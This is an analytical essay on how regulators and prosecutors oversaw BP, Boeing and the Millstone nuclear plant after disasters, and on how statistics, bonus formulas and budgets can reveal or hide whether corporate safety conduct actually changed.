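In January 2013 a federal court accepted a guilty plea from the BP subsidiary responsible for the Macondo well. The charges included manslaughter for each of the 11 deaths, and obstruction of Congress for misleading it about how much oil was escaping. BP agreed to pay $4 billion and serve five years of probation, the longest term the law allowed.

Probation alone had done little for BP's safety. When the well blew out in 2010, other BP subsidiaries were already on probation for the Texas City explosion and for a 2006 oil spill in Alaska. The Texas City probation began in March 2009 and required BP to comply with its settlement with OSHA. Seven months later OSHA penalised BP for failing to correct hazards, but it still completed its probation on schedule in 2012.

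The new sentence therefore added three outsiders. The Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013) describes their jobs. A process safety monitor would review how BP controlled the risk of a major accident when drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. An ethics monitor would work on the company's code of conduct and its honesty with regulators. According to BP, each monitor had a four-year term. Prosecutors and the probation office would be told of any possible breach of the law that either monitor found.

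The third outsider, an auditor, checked whether BP was meeting a long list of technical conditions. One required BP to test the competence of the people who supervised its rigs, because two of them had misread the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon. Another required it to keep a safety organisation with authority to stop any operation it considered unsafe. BP had already given its Safety and Operational Risk division the power to intervene, but during the probation, abolishing that kind of authority over its Gulf drilling would have broken a court order.

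#### The ban on federal contracts

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put more commercial pressure on BP by suspending it from new federal contracts in November 2012. PBS reported that for 16 months BP could not lease more offshore oil and gas areas or renew its fuel contracts with the US military. BP sued to overturn the ban, then dropped the case in March 2014 when it reached a five-year agreement with the EPA. At the time, the government was about to offer more than 40 million acres of the Gulf for lease.

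EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) gave the monitors more support than the plea had. BP would be in material breach if it did not adopt the process safety monitor's final recommendations or provide the money and staff to carry them out. The agreement also extended the ethics monitor's work to BP's other US businesses and added a second auditor. BP's internal list of risks included a return of the ban if it broke the agreement.

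#### What the monitors recommended

The process safety monitor issued his first report in July 2015, two and a half years after the sentence. It contained 113 recommendations, according to BP's annual report to the EPA (BP, 2016). BP had the right to object, and a month later it told the monitor and the Justice Department that the recommendations might exceed the court order, conflict with the law or be inadvisable.

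By the end of October, BP and the monitor had agreed on 83 alternative recommendations and merged or dropped ten others, leaving 20 in dispute. The two sides met the Justice Department and the offshore safety regulator in November, and the department gave its decision in December. BP then planned to adopt ten more alternatives. Two recommendations had to wait for new federal rules, and the remaining eight were dropped or merged into others.

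This was a reasonable way to settle disagreements. The monitor proposed changes, the company used its knowledge of drilling to challenge them, and the government decided what they could not resolve. But BP's report gives the number of recommendations without describing them, so readers cannot tell whether BP got rid of badly drafted recommendations or expensive ones.

According to the report, the ethics monitor made recommendations on the board's role, the handling of investigations, and business managers' role in enforcing the code of conduct. BP responded by inviting the heads of its main operating businesses to join its executive ethics committee and by building a single system for tracking investigations. It also consulted him when it chose a new head of ethics and compliance. Neither monitor found a breach of the court's terms in 2015, and the court's auditor found no failure to comply.

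The probation was due to end in January 2018, and the EPA agreement ended in March 2019.

### Boeing's prosecution

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. On the same day they filed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors put a charge on hold and later drop it if the company keeps its promises. Boeing accepted responsibility and promised an effective programme to prevent and detect fraud. The agreement did not require an independent monitor.

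In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken this promise. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the company had failed to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The decision came four months after the door plug accident, but it concerned Boeing's fraud controls, not the missing bolts.

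#### From a monitor to a consultant

In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent compliance monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor, as The Texas Lawbook reported. The case was then heading for trial.

In May 2025 the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, on top of the $243.6 million fine it had already paid. The new money included $444.5 million for the families of crash victims and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing no longer had to plead guilty or accept a monitor, but it would hire a compliance consultant it chose itself.

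The consultant does report findings directly to the government, which is an important feature of a monitor. But the consultant's job is to improve Boeing's anti-fraud programme, according to Claims Journal. Although this could help the FAA get honest answers from Boeing, it gives the consultant little reason to check how mechanics record the removal of parts.

Government lawyers argued that the agreement was quicker than a trial and might produce a better result, because they could lose in court (FlightGlobal). O'Connor was unconvinced. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), he pointed out that the department had first said Boeing's failure to reform itself justified a monitor, but now expected Boeing to reform with a consultant the company had picked. He wrote that the agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep airline passengers safe.

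Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. Fortune (2025) reported that a judge cannot refuse a dismissal for that reason alone. O'Connor had rejected the plea deal to try to get a more independent monitor, but the eventual result was weaker oversight than the deal would have provided.

#### The families' objections

According to Insurance Journal (2025), some families of the crash victims did not oppose the settlement, while others wanted harsher penalties for Boeing and its executives and asked for a special prosecutor to take over. The objectors argued that Boeing needed an independent monitor.

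The families also had reasons to distrust the department. In February 2020, while it was investigating Boeing, the department told a representative of families from the Ethiopian Airlines crash that the company was not under criminal investigation. It then negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting them. O'Connor later found that the department had violated their rights as crime victims because of a legal error, not bad faith.

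The families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to set aside both agreements. Three judges refused on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). Boeing's breach had already ended the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left to set aside. The judges found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement and not misled them. They also held that victims' rights law did not let them review whether the dismissal served the public interest. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect in June.

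No court has found the consultant adequate. The one judge who considered the question thought the agreement was inadequate but could not block it, and the appeals court could not review his decision.

The department can revive the charge if it decides that Boeing has broken the new agreement. This gives Boeing a reason to cooperate with the consultant, but the threat is less convincing than it was in 2021 because the last time the department found a breach, Boeing ended up with another agreement and no conviction.

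### Millstone

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at Millstone. All three were shut down by late 1996, and the NRC had placed Millstone in a category of plants that needed its permission to restart. One NRC order required an outside contractor to check the company's corrections to the plant's design. A second order, in October, dealt with how managers treated employees.

Since 1991, the company's own studies had found that managers did not fix the problems employees raised and tended to punish people for raising them. An NRC review found that the agency received an average of 42 complaints a year about Millstone, a sign that the plant's own system for handling concerns was not working. Another internal study was unlikely to help, since the company had not effectively carried out the recommendations of earlier ones.

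#### The order

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required the company to write a plan for dealing with safety concerns and protecting the people who raised them, and to hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan. The company could propose a candidate, but the NRC had to approve it, and the outside team could not include anyone who had worked on the activities it would oversee.

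The overseers could go anywhere on the site. They observed managers, surveyed employees and investigated complaints of harassment. At least once a quarter they reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, and the company had to respond to every recommendation. If an employee did not want to take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseers would pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name.

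The order had no end date. Oversight would continue until the company showed "by its performance" that it had corrected the problem to the NRC's satisfaction.

The NRC approved a firm called Little Harbor Consultants. Its contract barred it from working for the plant's parent company for 12 months after the order ended, to keep it from writing flattering reports in the hope of more business. Most reviewers that BP, Boeing and the nuclear utilities hired had no publicly known restriction like this.

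#### Restart

Oversight did not immediately end the trouble at the plant. In the summer of 1997, a case of possible retaliation arose among employees working on motor-operated valves. The company and Little Harbor both investigated, and the company took corrective action. NRC staff judged the company's response prompt and thorough, but the agency was still considering enforcement in early 1999.

The NRC allowed Unit 3 to restart in June 1998, after its inspectors and Little Harbor had seen enough improvement. Little Harbor stayed on because a company might treat employees well only until it was allowed to restart its reactor. That August, NRC inspectors listed eight matters they still wanted to watch, including a management reorganisation and who would take over from Little Harbor. They returned in October and found adequate progress overall.

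In January 1999, the NRC's senior staff official recommended ending the order, citing seven months of sustained performance with little involvement from Little Harbor (Travers, 1999, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*). Commissioner Diaz agreed (Diaz, 1999, *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*). The NRC approved the restart of Unit 2 that April, according to NEAC, a Connecticut council that followed the plant's recovery.

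The company wanted to keep using Little Harbor for occasional assessments, which meant changing the 12-month restriction. NRC staff did not object, and several local people had asked for the firm to stay in some role. The change kept an experienced critic at the plant, but it also weakened the restriction, because if overseers can expect an exception when the order ends, they again have a reason to please the company.

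### Whether the company could resume business first

The three companies had very different reasons to satisfy the outsiders.

| | BP | Boeing, 2025 agreement | Millstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Criminal sentence after a plea deal | Agreement with prosecutors | Regulator's order |
| Who chose the outsider | BP, with Justice Department approval | Boeing | The company, with NRC approval |
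| Main penalty for failure | Revoked probation or a new contract ban | Revived criminal charge | Reactors stay shut |
| Could business resume first? | Yes | Yes | No, the NRC had to be satisfied |

BP kept drilling in the Gulf throughout. The contract ban was the government's best means of putting commercial pressure on BP, but the EPA lifted it 16 months before the process safety monitor delivered his first report, so BP could bid for new leases before anyone knew what he would recommend. The threat of another ban remained, but a company has more reason to act quickly to end a ban than to avoid one.

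Boeing's criminal case never limited how many aircraft the company could build or deliver. The FAA capped production separately, and that cap did not depend on the compliance consultant.

Millstone's owner could not sell power from its reactors until the NRC was satisfied with its treatment of employees. Little Harbor, the outside monitor, had no veto over restarting the plant, but a bad report from it could have kept the plant shut. Japan's regulator put similar pressure on TEPCO in 2021 by barring it from moving nuclear fuel at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

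A shutdown can hurt customers and workers, and the longer it lasts, the more pressure the regulator faces to accept partial progress. It also requires a regulator with the legal power to keep the business closed and enough inspectors to judge the overseers' reports. NRC staff visited Millstone about every three weeks after the restart was approved, so they did not have to rely on Little Harbor's reports alone. Prosecutors rarely have such technical staff and may have to rely heavily on the monitor.

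### Secrecy and the evidence on monitors

It is hard to tell whether monitors work in general. Governments tend to impose them on companies with bad records, so comparing those companies with others would make monitors look worse than they are. A company that has just had a disaster is also likely to improve somewhat even without a monitor. BP, for example, had created its new safety division and faced new offshore regulations before its monitors started work. To isolate the monitors' effect, a researcher would need to know what each monitor found, what the company did about it and whether the same problem returned.

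Secrecy often prevents outsiders from checking whether a monitor improved safety. BP's sentence required a public website with compliance information, according to the Environmental Law Institute, and BP published annual progress reports. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana lists the plan for carrying out the sentence only in redacted form, among the papers of a later settlement. Outsiders can count the process safety monitor's recommendations in BP's report, but they can't tell from it whether those recommendations made drilling safer.

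As with INPO's inspections, confidentiality can encourage candour, and a report on drilling may also contain commercial information. Millstone protected employees while publishing much more. Between May 1997 and January 1999, Little Harbor, the company and the NRC held about a dozen public meetings near the plant to discuss progress (NRC). Local people could compare what they heard there with what employees told them.

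Complaints to the NRC fell substantially in the last months of 1998, and employee surveys remained positive. Fewer complaints might have meant that people were afraid to speak, so the surveys and the agency's own visits were important. This evidence of improvement is better than any for BP or Boeing, but it covers only a few months after the first restart.

BP itself included a failure to sustain improvements in ethics and compliance "beyond the term of the Monitor" in one of its internal lists of significant business risks, which Democrats on a congressional committee later published (BP).

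## Measuring whether conduct changed

BP saw a risk that its improvements would not last after its monitors left. Checking whether they lasted would require measuring more than BP usually publishes. After a disaster, a company can report the structures it has created, such as a board committee; its activity, such as audits and completed recommendations; its accidents; or its conduct, meaning what people do when safety conflicts with the schedule. Companies mostly report structures and activity, which reveal the least about safety.

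### Structures and activity

A board can create a committee within weeks of an accident, and managers can schedule and complete a year of audits. The company controls these activities, so counts of them nearly always look good. Regulators find the counts convenient too, because an inspector can easily confirm that a committee exists but not that it changed anyone's mind. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted in 2013 that BP's executives were using process safety indicators, it did not mention in its explanation any decision that an executive had made differently because of one.

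Totals can also hide whether the most important work is finished. BP's *Sustainability Report 2014* said the company had completed 25 of the 26 recommendations in the Bly report on the Macondo blowout. The remaining one was to test revised standards for well control and monitoring, and failures in those areas were a major part of what went wrong on the Deepwater Horizon.

These measures are better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. The lack of a safety committee on Boeing's board before 2019 and the overdue inspections at Texas City were warnings. But a full set of structures proves little, because workers at the Toledo refinery had a written right to stop work, and the refinery had head office guidance on overfilling, before its fatal fire.

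### Conduct

The best evidence of conduct is a decision that cost the company money. BP shut down a production platform to repair its fire-water pumps. TEPCO began repairing broken intruder detectors within a day after its regulator stopped it from moving fuel. Repair time is a good measure because it shows what managers were willing to pay for, whatever they said about their priorities.

Other companies could publish similar figures. A refinery could report how many overdue inspections of critical equipment its managers postponed again, and who approved each delay. Boeing could report how often its "move ready" rule held an aircraft in place, and how often managers moved one anyway after a risk assessment. A safety department could report how many of its objections changed a plan.

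A site where nobody stopped work all year may have been very safe, or its workers may have been afraid to object. Surveys and interviews can help show which, as they did for the expert panel that examined Boeing. Setting targets for such figures would also distort them, because a manager rewarded for stopping work could stop a lot of trivial jobs. An outside reviewer could avoid this problem by picking 20 postponed repairs at random and tracing what happened to each.

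### BP's record on process safety events

Accident counts are harder for a company to control, and the oil industry has a standard way of producing them. The American Petroleum Institute divides process safety events into four tiers:

- Tier 1 is a release from a process with the most serious consequences. It harms a worker, causes a damaging fire or explosion, affects the community or exceeds a set quantity.
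- Tier 2 is a release with lesser consequences.
- Tier 3 is a near miss, such as an occasion when a safety system had to step in.
- Tier 4 covers the condition of safeguards, such as overdue inspections.

Companies usually publish only Tiers 1 and 2. BP has reported the following counts since 2010.

| Year | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Total | Changes that affect comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 74 | 213 | 287 | |
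| 2011 | 74 | 241 | 315 | |
| 2012 | 43 | 154 | 197 | |
| 2013 | 20 | 110 | 130 | Texas City and Carson refineries sold |
| 2014 | 28 | 95 | 123 | |
| 2015 | 20 | 83 | 103 | |
| 2016 | 16 | 84 | 100 | |
| 2017 | 18 | 61 | 79 | |
| 2018 | 16 | 56 | 72 | |
| 2019 | 26 | 72 | 98 | Recently acquired assets included |
| 2020 | 17 | 53 | 70 | |
| 2021 | 16 | 46 | 62 | |
| 2022 | 17 | 33 | 50 | |
| 2023 | 9 | 30 | 39 | Toledo refinery sold |
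| 2024 | 3 | 35 | 38 | Several acquired businesses left out |
| 2025 | 5 | 22 | 27 | Several acquired businesses left out |

The total number of events fell by more than 90 percent in 15 years, partly because BP became smaller. Between 2010 and 2014, the hours worked by its employees and contractors fell from 423 million to 357 million. The number of events fell by 57 percent over the same period, but the number per hour worked fell by 49 percent.

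Hours worked are an imperfect measure because a refinery can leak no matter how many people work there. BP's refineries processed 29 percent less oil in 2014 than in 2010, mostly because of the sales in 2013. But even if every event had happened at a refinery, the number of events per barrel would have fallen by about 40 percent. The sales could also have lowered the count by removing sites that leaked more than average, in which case any later leaks there would be counted in the new owners' statistics.

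For later years, hours worked have to be calculated from injury figures. BP reported an injury rate of 0.166 per 200,000 hours in 2019 and said this meant 155 fewer injuries than five years earlier, when there were 428. That implies 273 injuries over about 329 million hours, which gives a rate of 30 process safety events per 100 million hours, compared with 34 in 2014. Most of the improvement per hour between 2010 and 2019 therefore came in the first four years.

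The 2019 figure includes assets BP had bought in the previous 18 months. BP said that without them the total would have fallen slightly instead of rising. But BP left six acquired businesses out of its 2025 safety data because it was still integrating their reporting. One was Archaea Energy, a gas producer it had bought in 2022. There may be good reasons for the delay, but a count that leaves out new businesses for three years will look better than one that includes them.

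BP also changed its description of a Tier 1 event. In its reports for 2014 and 2016, the definition included "costly damage to equipment". By 2019, it referred to damage from a fire or explosion and included effects on the community, so the earliest and latest counts may not cover exactly the same events.

A bigger problem is that each event counts once, however severe. A fire that kills two people and a large leak that hurts nobody each count as one Tier 1 event. BP reported 19 percent fewer events in 2022 than in 2021, even though the Toledo fire happened in 2022.

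### Testing one fall for noise

BP reported 27 events in 2025, down 29 percent from 38 in 2024, but counts this small vary a lot by chance.

Suppose the underlying risk was the same in both years and the events were independent of each other. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation, or typical random variation, of about the square root of their sum:

√(38 + 27) = √65 ≈ 8.1

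The actual difference was 11, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for significance at the 5 percent level. Even if nothing had changed, a difference of 11 or more in either direction would occur about 17 percent of the time. Chance could produce even larger differences if events cluster, for example because one badly maintained unit leaks repeatedly.

In 2025, Tier 1 events rose from three to five, a difference with almost no statistical meaning, and oil spills of at least one barrel rose from 96 to 110. The fall in the total is therefore weak evidence that BP became safer that year.

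The longer trend is much more convincing. Between 2010 and 2014 the total fell by 164, about eight times its standard deviation of 20. The fall from 62 in 2021 to 27 in 2025 is 3.7 standard deviations. BP's sites have fewer releases than they used to, but the counts do not show why, because BP created its central safety function, sold refineries, faced new offshore rules and accepted outside monitors within a few years of each other.

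### A decade without a disaster

Disasters are much rarer than leaks, so they are even harder to learn from. A company that has one disaster every ten years on average, with the same risk every year, has an e^(−t/10) chance of getting through *t* years without one. For ten years this is e^(−1), or 37 percent, so more than a third of such companies would go a decade without a disaster even if they didn't improve at all.

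To reject a rate of one disaster per decade at the 5 percent level, the company would need about 30 years without a disaster. At that rate, the probability of a clean record over t years, e^(−t/10), falls to 0.05 when t = 10 × ln 20. Few chief executives or directors stay for even about 15 years.

If a reform halves the risk, to one disaster every 20 years, the chance of a decade without a disaster rises to 61 percent. After such a decade, someone who had thought the reform was equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing should be only 62 percent confident that it worked.

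By December 2026 BP had gone more than 16 years without another accident as deadly as the Deepwater Horizon explosion. If such accidents happened once a decade on average, BP would still have had about a 19 percent chance of going that long without one. The record is therefore mildly encouraging, but it falls well short of proving that BP's conduct changed.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. Hopkins, who studies industrial disasters, argues that companies relax as the years pass without one, and cites some evidence from oil and gas that disasters recur after roughly ten years. If he is right, companies can avoid another disaster more easily in the first decade than in later ones.

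Researchers could collect 30 years of experience in one year by watching 30 companies. This would help them estimate an industry's risk, but it would not show whether any particular company had changed.

### What the nuclear figures show

Change is easier to measure in the American nuclear industry because it has many similar plants and decades of records. One common measure is the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, or roughly a year. A typical reactor had several a year in the early 1980s, but by the 2000s many went a whole year without one. The NRC also tracked "significant events", which are more serious failures or losses of safety equipment, and these became much rarer from the late 1980s.

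INPO's supporters can reasonably cite this record, but it may also reflect the NRC's tighter rules and the new training and procedures that followed Three Mile Island. Over the same years, staff became more experienced at running plants that were initially new to them, and replaced equipment that kept failing. Utilities also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing.

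Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. They could instead study whether plants improved more after a bad INPO rating than after a bad NRC inspection, but INPO's ratings are secret.

Fewer automatic shutdowns do not always mean a plant is safer. An automatic shutdown means that something went wrong and the protection system worked. A plant could reduce the number of shutdowns by fixing faulty equipment, or by keeping a reactor running when it should stop. At Davis-Besse, acid corroded the reactor lid while the industry's figures were improving. The corrosion did not trigger a shutdown, so counting shutdowns could not have revealed it.

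### Studies of boards and committees

Many safety experts want at least one director who understands major hazards. The Global Tailings Review's *Addressing the Organisational Weaknesses that Contribute to Disaster* (2020) quotes a British industry principle that one board member should be "fully conversant" in process safety management. This advice is sensible, but it is based on what went wrong in past accidents, not on comparisons of companies with and without such a director.

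The best statistical evidence concerns a related question, whether independent directors make workplaces safer. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang compared how injury rates changed at companies that had to alter their boards and at companies that already complied. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a national fall in injuries.

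Guo and Wang used data from 1996 to 2008 on 377 parent companies, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. The 88 companies that had to make their boards more independent controlled nearly 1,600 workplaces. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024), Guo and Wang report that injury and illness rates at these workplaces fell by 9 percent of the average, relative to the comparison group. The chance of breaking federal safety standards fell by 17 percent of the average.

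The paper also gives likely reasons for the gains. The affected companies invested more in safety and more often included safety targets in the chief executive's contract. The gains were concentrated in companies whose big shareholders were long-term investors that favoured good treatment of employees. Independent directors seem to have pushed for safety mainly where the owners wanted it.

This study's main strength is that the stock exchanges imposed the change on companies whether or not they had a bad safety record. But other researchers who examined the board reforms of the same period found that injuries increased at companies that moved to independent boards, and that these companies became less likely to include safety in executives' pay. Outside directors may scrutinise cuts to safety budgets, but they may also demand higher short-term earnings. Because the findings conflict, the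 9 percent figure is best treated as one estimate rather than a settled effect.

The evidence on board committees is weaker. SafeWork NSW's *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders phase 1 report* analysed large Australian listed companies over several years. Those with a board subcommittee on corporate social responsibility tended to have better safety outcomes, as did those that considered safety in executives' pay. But a company that already cares about safety is more likely to create such a committee, so the committee may result from good conduct rather than cause it.

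Research is better on safety committees inside workplaces, where employees and managers discuss hazards. Smith, Kirk and colleagues compared manufacturing injuries across US states from 1992 to 1997 in *Effect of State Workplace Safety Laws on Occupational Injury Rates*. They found that laws requiring these committees were associated with significantly lower injury severity rates. But states that pass such laws may also differ in other ways that affect injuries.

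Boudreau (2023) avoided that problem with an experiment at 84 clothing suppliers in Bangladesh. She worked with 29 multinational buyers and chose half the factories at random. For nearly a year, the buyers enforced a local law at those factories that requires safety committees. Compliance with the law increased. Because the choice was random, managers' existing attitudes to safety should not bias a comparison between the two halves.

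Most of this research measures injuries, which were a poor guide to process safety at Texas City. None of it tests whether a board safety committee prevents explosions or plane crashes.

### Bad years and rising reports

Companies usually reform after an unusually bad year, which is likely to be followed by a better one even without reform. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Imagine 20 identical refineries that each average ten leaks a year. By luck alone, the worst of them will typically have about 16 in a given year. If its owner then sends in a new safety team that does nothing useful, the refinery will still probably have about ten the next year, and the team will appear to have cut leaks by more than a third.

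The choice of starting year can have a similar effect. BP's website says that Tier 1 and Tier 2 events have fallen by 60 percent since 2019, and partly credits its safety leadership principles. That figure is correct for 2019 to 2023, but 2019 was the only year since 2011 in which the total rose. Measured from 2018, the fall was 46 percent. In 2009, Tony Hayward similarly measured BP's progress from the year of the Texas City explosion.

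Better detection can also make an increase in incidents look larger than it was. BP recorded 275 losses of containment in 2016, up from 235 the year before, but some of the increase came from automated monitoring at remote American sites, which detected leaks that people would have missed. Counted the old way, the total still rose, from 208 to 233.

Reports from employees are even harder to interpret. BP received nearly 5,000 concerns and enquiries in 2025, up from about 2,800 in 2024, after it encouraged its retail businesses to send theirs to a central database. An outsider can infer almost nothing from this increase about whether staff felt freer to speak. More reports are often a good sign after a reform, because people report more when they expect a response. The National Academies list several recommendations made after Macondo for better reporting of incidents and near misses. A manager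 who expects the number of reports to fall every year will discourage people from making them.

Comparing what people report with what instruments record can help distinguish better reporting from worse safety. At Texas City, for example, computer records showed high liquid levels that operators had not reported. If a refinery's instruments recorded 50 such events and its staff reported five, nine in ten went unreported. If staff reported 45 the next year and the instruments again recorded 50, reporting would have improved greatly even though the events were just as frequent.

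### What a convincing comparison would need

A fair test of a reform would compare sites that had adopted it with similar sites that had not yet. The company would choose its measures in advance, keep the definitions fixed and follow the same sites throughout, including any it sold. It could introduce the reform at sites in random order, so that managers could not start with those most likely to succeed. BP missed a chance to run such a test when it introduced its operating management system over several years before Macondo.

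Comparing companies is harder because they count incidents differently. Shell's *Safety data*, for instance, leaves out releases linked to sabotage, including two Tier 1 events in 2023. A comparison with BP would have to treat such events the same way at both companies.

Even a well-designed test needs enough events. Suppose a reform cuts releases by 30 percent. If the sites without it had 100 events and the sites with it had 70, the difference would be about 2.3 standard deviations, which is statistically significant by the usual test. But all of BP's reported sites had only 27 Tier 1 and Tier 2 events in 2025. If half of those sites served as the comparison group, that group would take more than seven years to reach 100 events.

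As a company has fewer serious releases, counting them becomes less useful for judging its next reform. It then has to rely on more frequent events, such as near misses, postponed repairs and objections that managers overrule. BP and other oil companies usually do not publish figures on these events.

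## Why reforms fade: pay, budgets, turnover and forgetting

BP bases part of its managers' pay on counts of process safety events. After their disasters, BP and Boeing tied bonuses closely to safety, but both later gave safety much less weight. Reforms can also weaken when a company cuts spending, people who remember the accident leave, or managers turn to other goals.

### BP's bonuses

Before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's overdue inspections and unfinished repairs did not count towards anyone's bonus. Individual performance plans in BP's drilling business also lacked process safety measures before the Macondo blowout five years later, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The board also criticised Transocean, the rig's owner, for giving too little weight to preventing major accidents when it set bonuses.

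In October 2010 Bob Dudley, BP's new chief executive, told staff that safety, compliance and the management of operational risk would be the "sole criterion" for bonuses in the operating businesses that quarter, Insurance Journal reported. He wanted no one to have to choose between performance and safety, according to Fortune's *A visit with BP's new CEO* (2011). But BP still judged the first three quarters on operational and financial goals as well as safety, according to *BP to base bonuses on safety* (Censky, 2010). The rule sent a clear message, but three months is too short to reward a manager for replacing corroded pipes.

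Two senior directors also received bonuses for 2010, according to The Independent's *BP bonuses for two directors despite US oil disaster*. BP paid no bonuses for group results that year, but the finance chief and the head of refining and marketing had beaten the targets for their own parts of the business.

BP then tried a longer test, holding back part of its directors' 2011 bonuses as shares that they would receive only if safety and environmental performance was good enough over three years. BP released the shares, citing "strong and consistent improvement" in its pay report for 2014. Three years is still short for judging the risk of a disaster. A company that averages one disaster a decade has a 74 percent chance (e^(−0.3)) of getting through three years without one, so its directors would usually pass that part of the test even if nothing had improved.

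By 2025 process safety made up 15 percent of BP's annual bonus formula, compared with 25 percent for cost reductions and 30 percent for cash flow. The rest depended on carbon emissions and how reliably BP's plants ran.

The formula set a target of six Tier 1 events, the most serious kind of release, although BP had recorded only three in 2024. It recorded five in 2025, so managers scored above target even though serious releases had increased. BP had a reasonable case for not using three as the target, because such small counts vary a lot by chance. Even so, an above-target safety score does not always mean that safety improved.

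The published scales also show how the formula traded safety against savings. Between the target and the maximum score, one fewer Tier 1 event added 0.0375 to a total score that could reach 2.00. An extra $240 million of cost reductions added the same amount:

0.075 × (1 ÷ 2) = 0.25 × (0.24 ÷ 1.6) = 0.0375

That exchange rate may be reasonable, since most releases cost far less than $240 million. But savings appear in the accounts within the year, while a postponed repair may not cause a release until after the manager has moved on.

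Four people died working for BP's businesses in 2025. BP cut the group bonus score from 1.63 to 1.59, or about 2.5 percent, because a contractor died at its Thorntons shops. The other three died at TravelCenters of America, a chain BP bought in 2023 and left out of the group bonus formula until the end of 2025. BP said it made a larger cut to the chain's local bonus plan, but did not give the amount.

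### Boeing's bonuses

In 2023 operational performance made up a quarter of the score that set bonuses in each of Boeing's three main businesses. After the door plug accident of January 2024, Boeing raised this to 60 percent for its commercial airplane business and based it entirely on safety and quality, according to *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024). Fortune (2024) described the new weighting as almost the exact reverse of the old one. The safety and quality measures included rework and unfinished jobs passed down the assembly line. They also rewarded staff for delivering 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023.

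The 60 percent weighting lasted one year. For 2025 Boeing replaced the separate scores with a single score for more than 100,000 employees. Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) says the company did this to unite its workforce around common goals. Financial results made up 80 percent of the new score. The other 20 percent covered safety and "execution", which included progress on defence programmes. Boeing kept this structure for 2026.

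The score for 2025 was 131 percent of target. According to Boeing's *2026 Investor Update* (2026), financial results contributed 116 points, and safety and execution contributed 15. Executives would have received more than their target bonus even with a zero on safety and execution. A zero would have cut chief executive Kelly Ortberg's $3.93 million bonus by $450,000, which was about 2 percent of his total target pay for the year. The board could have cut his bonus further through his individual score, but it gave all the top executives 100 percent.

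Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 15 points came from safety, because the board's compensation committee set no separate weights. They also cannot easily check the achievements behind the score. The proxy statement says Boeing cut rework by 60 percent across its airplane programmes, while the investor update says 30 percent for the 737 and 787. The figures may use different starting dates or definitions.

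Under the new formula, executives lose money over a hazard only if it causes an accident, and they can collect several years of bonuses before it does. The formula may still give them some reason to prevent accidents, because accidents are expensive and reduce cash flow. Some Boeing executives did lose a lot of money this way. The performance-based shares that made up 55 percent of their 2023 awards paid nothing, partly because the door plug accident slowed production, but they still received the other 45 percent, which did not depend on performance.

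Boeing's best idea was a narrower pay condition. Executives stood to lose at least a quarter of their performance shares for 2024 to 2026 unless the company completed two tasks by the end of 2024. One was to survey how well employees had absorbed the safety management system. The other was to set limits that would determine when an aircraft needed a risk assessment before moving along the production line. That task closely matches the "move ready" rule, under which Boeing had assessed more than 5,000 moves by early 2026. The pay condition covered only one set of awards, but the rule is still in use. Boeing doesn't report how many aircraft it has held back under the rule.

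### How a safety target can reward silence

Suppose a refinery pays a bonus if staff report no more than seven leaks in a year. In the first year it has 10 leaks and staff report 80 percent of them, so the count is eight and nobody gets the bonus. The next year it has 15 leaks but staff report only 40 percent, so the count falls to six and everyone gets the bonus.

Leaks can go unrecorded even if no manager orders a cover-up. An operator who reports a small leak may cost colleagues money, and a supervisor can describe the leak as routine maintenance. Leaving a leak out of a database is also much easier than preventing one, which takes money and years of work.

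Companies can reduce this problem by basing pay on events that are hard to hide, such as fires, deaths, or an overfilled tower, which instruments can record even if nobody reports it. But serious events are rare, so a bonus based on them depends heavily on luck. Near misses are common enough to measure progress, but staff can easily fail to report them. A company that needs to hear about near misses should avoid paying people for having few of them. It could instead pay managers to fix reported problems on time, with an outside reviewer checking a random sample.

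### Budgets and production pressure

In its report on Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost cutting and production pressure from BP's executives had harmed process safety at the refinery. That could happen even if nobody deliberately withheld money from safety work, because an executive who orders a 25 percent budget cut can leave someone at the refinery to decide which inspection to postpone.

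The evidence that a budget cut made a site more dangerous is much stronger when an investigator can trace the saving to a missing safeguard. The cut alone does not show this, since companies waste some of what they spend on safety. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the vent system at Texas City to a flare, but the refinery chose a cheaper option. Three years later flammable liquid shot out of the open stack. TEPCO cut a maintenance contract at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the contractor halved its team, and repairs to broken intruder detectors took longer.

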